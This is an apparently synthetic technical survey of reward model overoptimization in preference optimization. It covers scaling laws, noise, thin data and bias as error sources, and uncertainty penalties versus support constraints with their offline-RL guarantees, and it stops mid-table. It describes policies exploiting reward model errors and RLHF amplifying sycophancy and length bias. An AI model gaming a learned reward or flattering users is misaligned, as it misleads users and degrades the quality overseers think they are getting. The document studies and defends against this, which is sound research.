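# Penalizing uncertain reward or limiting a model to supported outputs: two responses to reward model error in preference optimization

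## How optimizing a learned reward goes wrong

Preference optimization trains language models on human judgments of their outputs. People choose the better of two responses, and a reward model learns from many such choices to give any response a score, r̂. The language model then learns to produce responses with high scores. The language model being trained is called the policy, π, and the fixed model it starts from is the reference model, π_ref. The best-known version of preference optimization is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

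A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. Optimizing a policy against it moderately usually improves responses. Past some point, the policy produces more responses that the reward model scores too highly, so the score keeps rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimization. One approach to this problem lowers the reward where the estimate is uncertain. Another limits the policy to outputs that the reference model or the preference data covers.

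### Learning a reward from comparisons

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, the response a labeler preferred, y_w, and the response the labeler rejected, y_l. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

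Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response has a reward, and the probability that a labeler chooses one response over another depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. To build the reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and minimize the following loss over the preference pairs:

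L(r̂) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) ) ]

The loss is small when the preferred response scores well above the rejected one, and large when the order is wrong.

This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so the comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding any number C(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards that differ only in this way imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in RLHF, so the ambiguity is harmless when a single reward model is used.

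The offset of a reward model's scores matters when several models score the same response. Suppose one model scores every answer to a prompt between 4 and 6, and another scores them all between −1 and 1. The lower score then always comes from the second model, regardless of the answer's quality. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and median across models are then meaningless. They add a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair toward zero.

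### Optimizing against the reward

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training. The reference model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Raising n increases the optimization pressure. With n = 1, the output is an ordinary sample from the reference model, and with n = 1,000 it typically comes from the top 0.1% or so of that model's responses, as the reward model ranks them.

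Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, in small steps. In RLHF the objective usually includes a price for moving away from the reference model:

maximize over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's own responses. The KL coefficient β sets the price. This KL-regularized objective has an exact solution:

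π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r̂(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The factor Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal policy is the reference model with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting favor high-reward responses more strongly. PPO only approximates this policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the solution above to express the reward in terms of the policy: r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes a difference. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model:

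L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Training becomes classification on a fixed set of preference pairs, and the policy generates no responses during training. The log ratio between the policy and the reference model still acts as a reward, and any flaws in the preference data carry over into it.

### The 2022 scaling laws

Human evaluations showed overoptimization before anyone had measured it carefully. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained summarization policies with PPO at different KL coefficients and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Fitting a quantitative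 law to this effect takes many measurements, each of which needs many human labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by replacing the human labelers with a reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters, and Ouyang and colleagues had trained it on human comparisons. Its score, the gold reward, stood in for true quality. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies on 90% of these pairs and kept the other 10% for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

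One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled responses, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, a description of a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Single questions do not follow a clean trend, however. Among 30,000 responses, a description of a pothole had the highest proxy score, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold reward is the output of a model with errors of its own, so "true quality" in this design means only agreement with that model.

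Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores follow simple curves. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average reward to zero and measured distance from it as d = √KL. For best-of-n they found

R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

where R is the gold reward and each method has its own constants a and b. (The original paper calls them α and β; the latter has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) The constant a describes how fast optimization pays at first, and b describes how fast the returns turn into losses. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small distances.

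The invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.2 illustrate the shape of the best-of-n curve. The gold reward peaks at a²/(4b) = 1.25, where d = a/(2b) = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). At d = 5, or 25 nats, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues computed the divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. By that formula, reaching the peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and reaching the point of zero gain would take about 200 billion. With these constants, best-of-n could overshoot its peak but would hardly ever lose its entire gain. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because further training steps can move the policy to larger distances.

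The best-of-n curve also closely predicted results outside the range used to choose its form. The researchers chose the form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, and the change was smooth enough to predict the peak gold reward from the size of the proxy. More preference data also helped, but proxies of every size barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same data did not improve the gold score, while one pass over four times as much data improved it substantially. A larger policy started from a higher gold score and gained less than a smaller one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

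The field began with these results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits them with establishing the scaling laws of overoptimization, and *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since added the role of data size.

The pattern also extends to methods that train no reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained summarization models of three sizes with DPO and two related losses, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence from the reference model grew. With the weakest constraint, performance peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d,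 the form of the best-of-n law. The rise and fall is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

### Why KL divergence cannot compare methods

KL divergence can be used to compare optimization pressure within one method, where a policy at 10 nats is more heavily optimized than one at 5, but not across methods, because it grows differently in each. Best-of-n stays close to the reference model, and its divergence grows roughly with log n. In PPO, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n both to improve the gold reward and to degrade it.

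This is because KL divergence counts every change in the policy, whether or not it affects reward. A policy can accumulate divergence by changing its choice of synonyms, without changing the proxy or gold score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior greatly while adding little KL divergence. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

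*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the divergence of the best-of-n policy, although earlier papers had assumed it was the exact value. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The policy can at most return the better output every time, so its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9. The formula is accurate when every response is very unlikely, as with long free text, but inaccurate when the model has a few likely answers.

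### Three sources of error

Noise in the labels is the simplest way for a reward model to go wrong. The contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, so a large share of pairs could have gone either way. To see what noise does under optimization, Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. If both parts follow a normal distribution, selecting for a high proxy score gives an expected gold gain of

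gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. The noise shrinks the gain but never turns it into a loss, since more proxy reward always brings some more gold reward. Noise of this kind can explain disappointing returns, but not a gold reward that falls as the proxy reward rises.

Too little data in a region does more damage. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares 1 with 2 a thousand times, and 1 with 3 only once. The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the difference in reward between 1 and 2. In the single comparison, the Bradley-Terry model gives response 3 a 27% chance of winning. If it wins, nothing in the data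 contradicts the result, so the loss keeps falling as the reward model scores response 3 further above response 1, without limit. A policy that maximizes this learned reward chooses response 3, whose true reward is 0. A thousand comparisons of 1 with 3 would have corrected the one unlucky label.

The same weakness appears in real reward models as disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each of three tasks, varying only the random seeds. On held-out data from the training distribution, the models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on the task and model size. Yet on summarization and dialogue, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners from the same 16 responses more than half the time. The preference data determined how the models scored ordinary responses, but not the extreme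 ones that optimization favors. This uncertainty is epistemic, because more labels on those extreme responses could reduce it.

Unlike errors from noise or thin data, a bias in the preference data will not go away with more data of the same kind. Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, is the best-analyzed case. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, which rules out noise and thin data as causes. If labelers favor answers that agree with the user, the reward model accurately learns that preference. Optimization, whether by KL-regularized training or best-of-n, then makes agreement more common whenever agreeing responses are overrepresented among the reference model's high-reward responses.

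Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor sycophantic responses. For each factual question in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling amplified whichever tendency the reward already favored, so as n grew, sycophancy became more frequent on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less frequent on the others, which were the majority.

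Other biases have the same origin. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favored responses with lists and similar structure 89.5% of the time and verbose responses 60.1% of the time, and traces these preferences to the training data. Removing the bias toward length is difficult because longer responses are often better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that two methods that weaken the link between reward and length also lower overall accuracy and more than double the failure rate on prompts where people prefer the longer answer.

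The sources of error can also overlap, as they do with length. Longer answers may be better throughout the range the labelers saw, so the reward model learns a sound rule from the data, and the policy may then apply that rule to lengths no labeler judged. Gao and colleagues expect failures outside the training distribution to explain most of the downturn in their own curves. Their design largely rules out the other sources, because the gold labels contain no random flips and cannot be biased when the gold model itself defines quality. The 2022 laws therefore describe how a proxy departs from its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

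### Two responses

The first response keeps the policy free to produce anything but makes doubtful rewards worth less:

maximize over π: E[ r̂(x, y) − λ·u(x, y) ]

Here u(x, y) is an estimate of the uncertainty in the reward, for example the variance across an ensemble of reward models, and the penalty weight λ sets how much it counts. The other response leaves the reward alone and restricts the choice of outputs:

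maximize over π: E[ r̂(x, y) ], subject to π(y | x) = 0 wherever π_ref(y | x) < ε

The threshold ε marks where support ends. Some methods test support against the preference data instead of the reference model.

Both formulas address errors caused by sparse data. An uncertainty penalty works if the uncertainty estimate u is large where the reward is wrong, but it fails if the reward models in the ensemble make the same mistake. A support constraint needs no uncertainty estimate, but it excludes rare outputs, whether good or bad. Neither method has an obvious way to counter a bias learned from the data. Reward models trained on the same biased labels tend to agree, so u stays small. A sycophantic answer is often an ordinary output of the reference model, so the support constraint allows it.

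Stiennon and colleagues say that one purpose of the KL penalty in RLHF is to keep the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model saw in training. But the penalty limits only the policy's average distance from the reference model, so it does not confine the policy to supported outputs. Suppose the reference model gives a response with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above all others. With β = 0.1, the exact solution multiplies the response's relative weight by e^10, about 22,000, and the optimal policy produces it 69% of the time. The divergence is only 5.7 nats, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio. A policy that always gave one particular answer with a reference probability of 1 in 300 would have the same divergence, even if labelers had judged that answer often enough to make its reward reliable.

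Another mismatch is that the penalty measures distance from the reference model, whereas the reward model is accurate near the responses that labelers compared. Eisenstein and colleagues note that those responses generally do not come from the reference model, so a policy can stay close to the reference model and still produce responses unlike most of the reward model's training data.

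## What offline reinforcement learning theory promises for each approach

Penalizing uncertain rewards and restricting the policy both have counterparts in offline reinforcement learning, which studies how to choose actions using only a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) sorts the field's successful methods into two overlapping groups, those that lower the estimated value of actions the data cover poorly and those that keep the policy away from such actions. Each approach has a short mathematical guarantee, but the guarantees need different assumptions.

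### A fixed set of judgments

Preference optimization becomes an offline problem once the labelers have finished. DPO trains only on the fixed pairs. PPO generates new responses, but the reward model scores them, and only new human labels would add information about the true reward r. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is a context, the response is an action, and each response receives a single reward. The main points can be shown with one prompt, so the notation omits the prompt for now.

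With fresh labels, the policy produces overrated responses, people judge them, and their estimates tend to fall. Offline, no new labels correct these estimates, so choosing the highest estimate favors responses that were overestimated by chance. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with noisy scores in place of comparisons. Each time response y appears in the dataset, its score is r(y) plus random noise with variance 1. The average of its n(y) scores therefore has a standard deviation of 1/√n(y), which is largest for the responses with the fewest scores. Although each average is unbiased, the highest of several averages tends to overestimate the reward of its response.

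Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and has been scored 100 times, while ten others have a true reward of 0 and have been scored once each. The estimate for the good response almost always falls between 0.7 and 1.3, but the highest of the other ten scores averages about 1.5. A greedy policy, which picks the response with the highest estimate, therefore picks one of the ten worse responses about 82% of the time.

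### The guarantee for a penalty

Suppose that some function Γ bounds the error of the reward estimate at every response:

|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ Γ(y) for all y

This Γ takes the place of λ·u in the penalized objective. Let π̂ be the policy that maximizes E[r̂ − Γ], and let π be any other policy, called the comparator. The loss of π̂ against π is the difference in true reward, which splits into three parts:

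E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] = E_π[ r − (r̂ − Γ) ] + ( E_π[r̂ − Γ] − E_π̂[r̂ − Γ] ) + E_π̂[ (r̂ − Γ) − r ]

The first part is at most 2·E_π[Γ], because r − r̂ never exceeds Γ. The second cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes the penalized reward. The third cannot be positive either, because r̂ − r never exceeds Γ. This leaves

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] ≤ 2·E_π[Γ]

The right-hand side depends only on the uncertainty at the comparator's responses. For a greedy policy without a penalty, the same steps give the bound E_π[Γ] + E_π̂[Γ]. The second term averages over the greedy policy's own responses, which tend to have large errors.

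In the example with eleven responses, let Γ = 3/√n(y). The penalty is then 0.3 for the good response and 3 for each of the others. The error bound holds for all eleven at once about 97% of the time. When it holds, the chosen response is at most 0.6 worse than the good one, so it can't be any of the worthless responses, which are worse by 1.

Jin and colleagues prove the general version, for multi-step tasks, where the penalties add up along the comparator's path. Their penalty is the exploration bonus used in online algorithms, with the sign reversed.

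The proof requires that r̂ − Γ not exceed r at any response, because the optimized policy may produce any of them. Underestimates matter only at the comparator's responses. If Γ is too small by some amount at a response that the optimized policy favors, the loss can grow by that amount. One badly overrated response with a small Γ is therefore enough to break the guarantee, and more optimization makes the policy more likely to produce it.

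### The guarantee for a constraint

For a constraint, let S be a set of responses on which the error is at most ε:

|r̂(y) − r(y)| ≤ ε for all y in S

Now let π̂ maximize E[r̂] among policies that produce only responses in S. Against any other policy π on S, the loss again has three parts:

E_π[r] − E_π̂[r] = E_π[r − r̂] + ( E_π[r̂] − E_π̂[r̂] ) + E_π̂[r̂ − r] ≤ ε + 0 + ε = 2ε

This result holds however wrong the reward model is outside S, but the comparator must also stay inside S. If the best response lies outside S, the policy also loses the difference in true reward between that response and the best one in S.

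The penalty thus requires a valid error bound for every response, including kinds that no labeler has judged, where errors are hardest to estimate. For the constraint, it is enough to test correctly whether a response is in S and to have a small reward error on the responses in S. A faulty test can admit an overrated response, which the policy may then choose, or exclude a good one.

The constraint's guarantee is also coarser, because ε is the largest error anywhere in S. If Γ = 3/√n(y) and S contains all responses with at least 100 scores, then ε is 0.3 and the constraint guarantees a loss of at most 0.6. The penalty guarantees a loss of at most 0.06 against a comparator whose response has 10,000 scores.

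### How a penalty becomes a constraint

The penalty Γ(y) = c/√n(y), where n(y) is the number of scores for response y, connects the two approaches. With c = 3, the penalty is 0.03 at 10,000 scores, 0.3 at 100, 3 at one and infinite at zero. Any policy that gives an unseen response a positive probability therefore has a penalized reward of minus infinity, so the best policy avoids all unseen responses, exactly as under a hard constraint.

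Conversely, a constraint is a penalty with two levels, where Γ is ε on S and infinite elsewhere. Subtracting the same ε from the estimated reward of every response in S does not change how those responses rank, so the penalized policy maximizes r̂ on S. The penalty guarantee then bounds the loss by 2ε, as before.

In practice the penalty can stay finite. Jin and colleagues add a constant to the count before taking its square root, and they raise any negative penalized reward to zero, the lowest possible reward. An unseen response then ranks no higher than the worst response.

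Counting does not work for text, however, because long responses rarely occur twice. Almost every response has a count of zero, so a penalty based on counts would rule out nearly every new response. Both approaches need to infer the reward of one response from judgments of similar ones.

### Covering one good policy

The bound 2·E_π[Γ] is small if the data cover the responses of one good comparator, however poorly they cover everything else. Researchers call this condition single-policy coverage. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) expresses it as an upper limit C on the ratio of how often a prompt comes up in use to how often the data contain that prompt with the comparator's response. With one prompt and a comparator that always gives the same response, C is one divided by that response's share of the data. If the response makes up 2% of 5,000 observations,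 C is 50 and the response has 100 observations. In general, Γ becomes c·√(C/N) for N observations, so a response that is one-tenth as common needs ten times as much data to reach the same Γ.

When there are many prompts, the data may not include the comparator's response to some of them. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper's proof bounds the expected loss from these gaps at 4C/(9N) times the number of prompts.

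Covering all policies is a much stronger requirement than covering a single policy, because every response then needs enough data, including the worst. The guarantee for a greedy policy requires this coverage, since the policy can choose a bad response if the reward model overestimates its reward. No preference dataset can cover every response individually. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 sequences of 20 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense that no labeler will see.

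Single-policy coverage also means the learned policy can outperform the model that generated its data. A model that mostly writes bad responses may still write enough good ones for training with the penalty to identify them. Jin and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the penalty's guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) challenges the conclusion that pessimism is the best choice. It studies rules that rank options by r̂ + α/√n, where r̂ is an option's estimated reward and n is the number of times the option appears in the data. A negative α is pessimistic, zero is greedy, and a positive α is optimistic because it rewards uncertainty. If α is suitably limited, all three kinds of rule achieve the best possible worst-case loss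 up to a logarithmic factor. This is because the worst case depends on the option with the least data, and no adjustment for uncertainty can make up for that lack of data.

The rules behave differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well when at least one good option has plenty of data, while the greedy rule also needs plenty of data on all the worse options. If only bad options have much data, pessimism picks one of them, while optimism tries an unseen option that may be better. When chance decides which of k options have plentiful data, Xiao and colleagues' bound on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k.

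The case for pessimism therefore depends on having good responses in the data. Many preference datasets probably contain them, since labelers usually judge the outputs of models that already write reasonable answers. There are also an enormous number of bad responses that nobody has judged, so rewarding uncertainty is unlikely to help when no new labels will follow.

### Why maximum likelihood can fail

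Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, extend pessimism from score data to comparison data. They assume the reward is linear, r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed list of d features and θ holds their weights. In a language model, the features would be the inputs to the final layer. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives θ̂, the maximum likelihood estimate of θ.

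A comparison between responses y₁ and y₀ gives information about θ only in the direction of the difference z = φ(y₁) − φ(y₀), so comparing two responses with the same value of a feature gives no information about that feature's weight. The matrix Σ, the average of z·zᵀ over all n comparisons, measures how well the data cover each direction. With high probability, the true θ lies in an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is narrow in well-covered directions and wide in poorly covered ones.

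The pessimistic version scores each response by the lowest reward that any θ in the ellipsoid gives it. The minimum has a simple form:

pessimistic reward = θ̂·(φ(y) − v) − f · √( (φ(y) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(y) − v) )

The second term is an uncertainty penalty. The factor f sets the size of the ellipsoid and shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The vector v is a reference feature vector. For a policy, the formula uses the average features of its responses. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of Σ keeps the matrix invertible.

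The reference vector is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. If two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them many times shows which is better but doesn't determine the weight of the first feature. If v = 0, the penalty for (1, 1) therefore grows without limit as the added constant shrinks. Setting v = (1, 0) cancels the shared feature and keeps the penalty small. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

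They then construct a case in which plain maximum likelihood fails however much data it has. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and there are four possible responses:

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | one with response 2 |
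| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | none |

Response 2 has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with response 3. If it wins, maximum likelihood makes the weight of the first feature positive, and the greedy policy chooses response 1 or 2, both of which have a reward at least 1 lower than response 4's. The other n − 1 comparisons cannot correct the error, because responses 1 and 2 share the first feature. The greedy policy's expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 for every n.

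The pessimistic version succeeds on the same data. The difference between responses 4 and 3 is (0, 1, 0), the same as between responses 1 and 2, so the n − 1 comparisons between 1 and 2 also show how much better 4 is than 3. With response 3 as the reference, the penalty on response 4 shrinks as 1/√n. The penalty on responses 1 and 2 stays large because it depends on a feature that only one comparison tested. The pessimistic policy therefore chooses response 3 when data are scarce and response 4 when they are plentiful. Zhu and colleagues simulated this case with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero with more data, but the greedy policy's loss did not.

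A support constraint works poorly in this case because the best response never appears in the data. A rule that allowed only frequently compared responses would allow 1 and 2, the two worst. Its guarantee would still hold, since the policy would learn to prefer 1 to 2, but it would be of little use. How often a response appears in comparisons does not show how well the data relate it to the alternatives.

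Choosing response 4 is safe only because the reward is linear in known features. Aouad and colleagues analyze the opposite extreme, in which the rewards of different responses are independent. A response that no labeler has compared then has the same expected reward as an average one, so choosing it brings no expected gain. How far a policy can safely go beyond the judged responses depends on how well the reward generalizes, and we can't determine that for language from either model.

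### From an adversarial reward model to a supervised loss

An ellipsoid describes the plausible weights of a linear reward, but a large neural network has no comparably simple set of plausible parameters. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, avoid defining such a set. They choose the best policy against an adversarial reward function:

maximize over π, minimize over r: η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y₀) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ] + L(r)

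The response y comes from the policy and y₀ from a baseline policy. L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data, and η sets the balance between the two terms. The minimization selects a reward function that gives the policy's responses low rewards relative to the baseline's, but L(r) penalizes reward functions that contradict the labels. The minimization can therefore lower the reward only slightly where comparisons are plentiful but much further where they are scarce, which penalizes uncertainty without an explicit Γ.

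Solving this objective directly would mean training a policy and a reward model against each other. Liu and colleagues first reverse the order, so that the minimization over r comes outside and the maximization over π inside. For a fixed r, the inner problem is the usual KL-regularized objective, with the exact solution π_r. Its maximum value is the average of β log Z(x), which leaves

minimize over r: η · E[ −r(x, y₀) + β log Z(x) ] + L(r)

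The substitution behind DPO, which expresses r in terms of π_r, then cancels log Z(x) and turns L(r) into the DPO loss. Terms that contain only π_ref do not affect the minimization. The final loss, which Liu and colleagues call Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is

minimize over π: L_DPO(π) − η·β · E[ log π(y₀ | x) ]

The added term is the supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline, so the method trains the policy both with DPO and to imitate those responses. This derivation links the two approaches because it starts from pessimism about rewards and arrives at a term that moves the policy toward the outputs in the data.

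An example with three responses shows what the supervised term does. Responses a, b and c have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The dataset is a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is smallest when b has zero probability, but it does not determine how to divide the rest between a and c. A policy that chooses a and c equally often is therefore optimal for DPO, even though its average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference model's 0.675. With the supervised term added, the optimal policy always chooses a.

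The supervised term is weaker than a support constraint because it keeps the policy producing the preferred responses but does not forbid others. If the policy shifts 30% of each preferred response's probability to unsupported responses, the log-probability of each preferred response falls by only 0.36, and the small weight η·β further reduces the effect on the loss.

Liu and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward relative to a comparator policy shrinks as 1/√N for N preference pairs. The bound grows with the square of a coverage coefficient, which measures how large the error in reward differences between the comparator and the baseline can be, relative to the typical error on the pairs in the data, for any reward function in the class. The coefficient needs to be finite only for the chosen comparator, so this is again a single-policy guarantee.

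To test RPO, they trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with η set to 0.005. GPT-4 compared responses to 150 held-out prompts for each model:

| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the reference model | 77.3% | 79.0% | 67.3% | 71.7% |
| Win rate of RPO against DPO | – | 56.0% | – | 54.0% |
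| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

RPO did better than DPO on every measure, but mostly by small margins. With 150 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 4 points, so neither direct comparison with DPO clearly differs from a tie. Liu and colleagues also found that preferred responses kept a higher probability under RPO than under DPO. They attribute the drop under DPO to overoptimization, but RPO's supervised term raises this probability by design. The experiments compare finished models and do not track gold reward as optimization pressure rises, so they show a modest benefit but do not show that RPO prevents the downturn in gold reward.

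### Assumptions that fail for neural reward models

The penalty guarantee needs an error bound that holds for every response at once. Zhu and colleagues derive one for fixed features, but training a neural reward model usually changes the features as well. They also analyze smooth nonlinear rewards, but that bound includes a term that depends on curvature and does not vanish with more data. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

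A standard reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss returns one number for each response, with no estimate of its own error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, which derives uncertainty penalties from an adversary that shifts the distribution of possible rewards for each response. The penalty requires a distribution that the standard model does not provide, and it helps only if the distribution's spread matches the true epistemic uncertainty.

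The derivation of RPO depends on swapping the order of maximization and minimization. Liu and colleagues justify this step for reward classes with a property close to convexity, which linear rewards have. Neural networks of a fixed size generally lack it, because averaging the outputs of two networks usually gives a function that no network of that size can represent. The theory also assumes exact minimization, which training only approximates. RPO may still work well with neural networks, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

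Even when the assumptions hold, the constants can make the bounds too large to be useful. The bound of Liu and colleagues contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000. No policy can lose more than 5 in reward in that case, so the bound is informative only when it is below 5. Getting it there would take more than 7 million preference pairs, even with the most favorable values for everything else. The Mistral model's dataset has about 60,000 prompts. The bounds are more useful for identifying which quantities matter, such as coverage of a good policy, than for estimating how much reward a given policy will lose.

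Liu and colleagues also extend their guarantee to a different set of prompts, provided that no kind of prompt is too much more common there than in training. To argue that this condition holds, they plot their benchmark and training prompts in two dimensions and find that the two sets overlap. Overlap in two of 1,536 dimensions is weak evidence, because the prompts can still differ in the others.

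All these guarantees also assume that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with r as the true reward, so they don't apply when the labels are biased.

Practical methods approximate the missing quantities, often using disagreement within an ensemble for Γ. For membership in S, they use probabilities under the reference model or the preference data, which measure how common an output is rather than how accurate its reward is. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as an approximate form of pessimism. Chi-squared penalties, which discourage very unlikely outputs more strongly than KL penalties do, have a single-policy guarantee.

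## How uncertainty penalties on reward are computed

Practical methods replace the error bound in the penalty guarantee with an uncertainty estimate, u(x, y), usually based on disagreement among several reward models. The methods differ in how they produce this estimate, how much compute it requires, and whether it grows when the policy moves away from the preference data.

### From several reward models to one score

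Developers usually build an ensemble from K copies of one language model. Each copy gets a new output layer with random initial weights and trains on the same preference pairs in a different random order. The copies give similar scores where the pairs determine the reward and may give different scores elsewhere. The training loss needs a centering term, like the one Eisenstein and colleagues use, to make the copies' scores comparable. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, calls this step crucial but often overlooked.

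During reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, all K models score it, and a rule turns the scores r₁, …, r_K into one reward. Three rules are common:

- Mean: m = (1/K) Σ rᵢ
- Worst case: the lowest of r₁, …, r_K
- Mean minus variance: m − λ · (1/K) Σ (rᵢ − m)²

The penalized reward replaces r̂(x, y) in the KL-regularized objective, and training continues as it would with a single reward model. Best-of-n sampling can also use the penalized reward to rank its samples.

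Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, test these rules with five members and λ = 0.5. With the same settings, three invented responses get the following rewards:

| Response | Member scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
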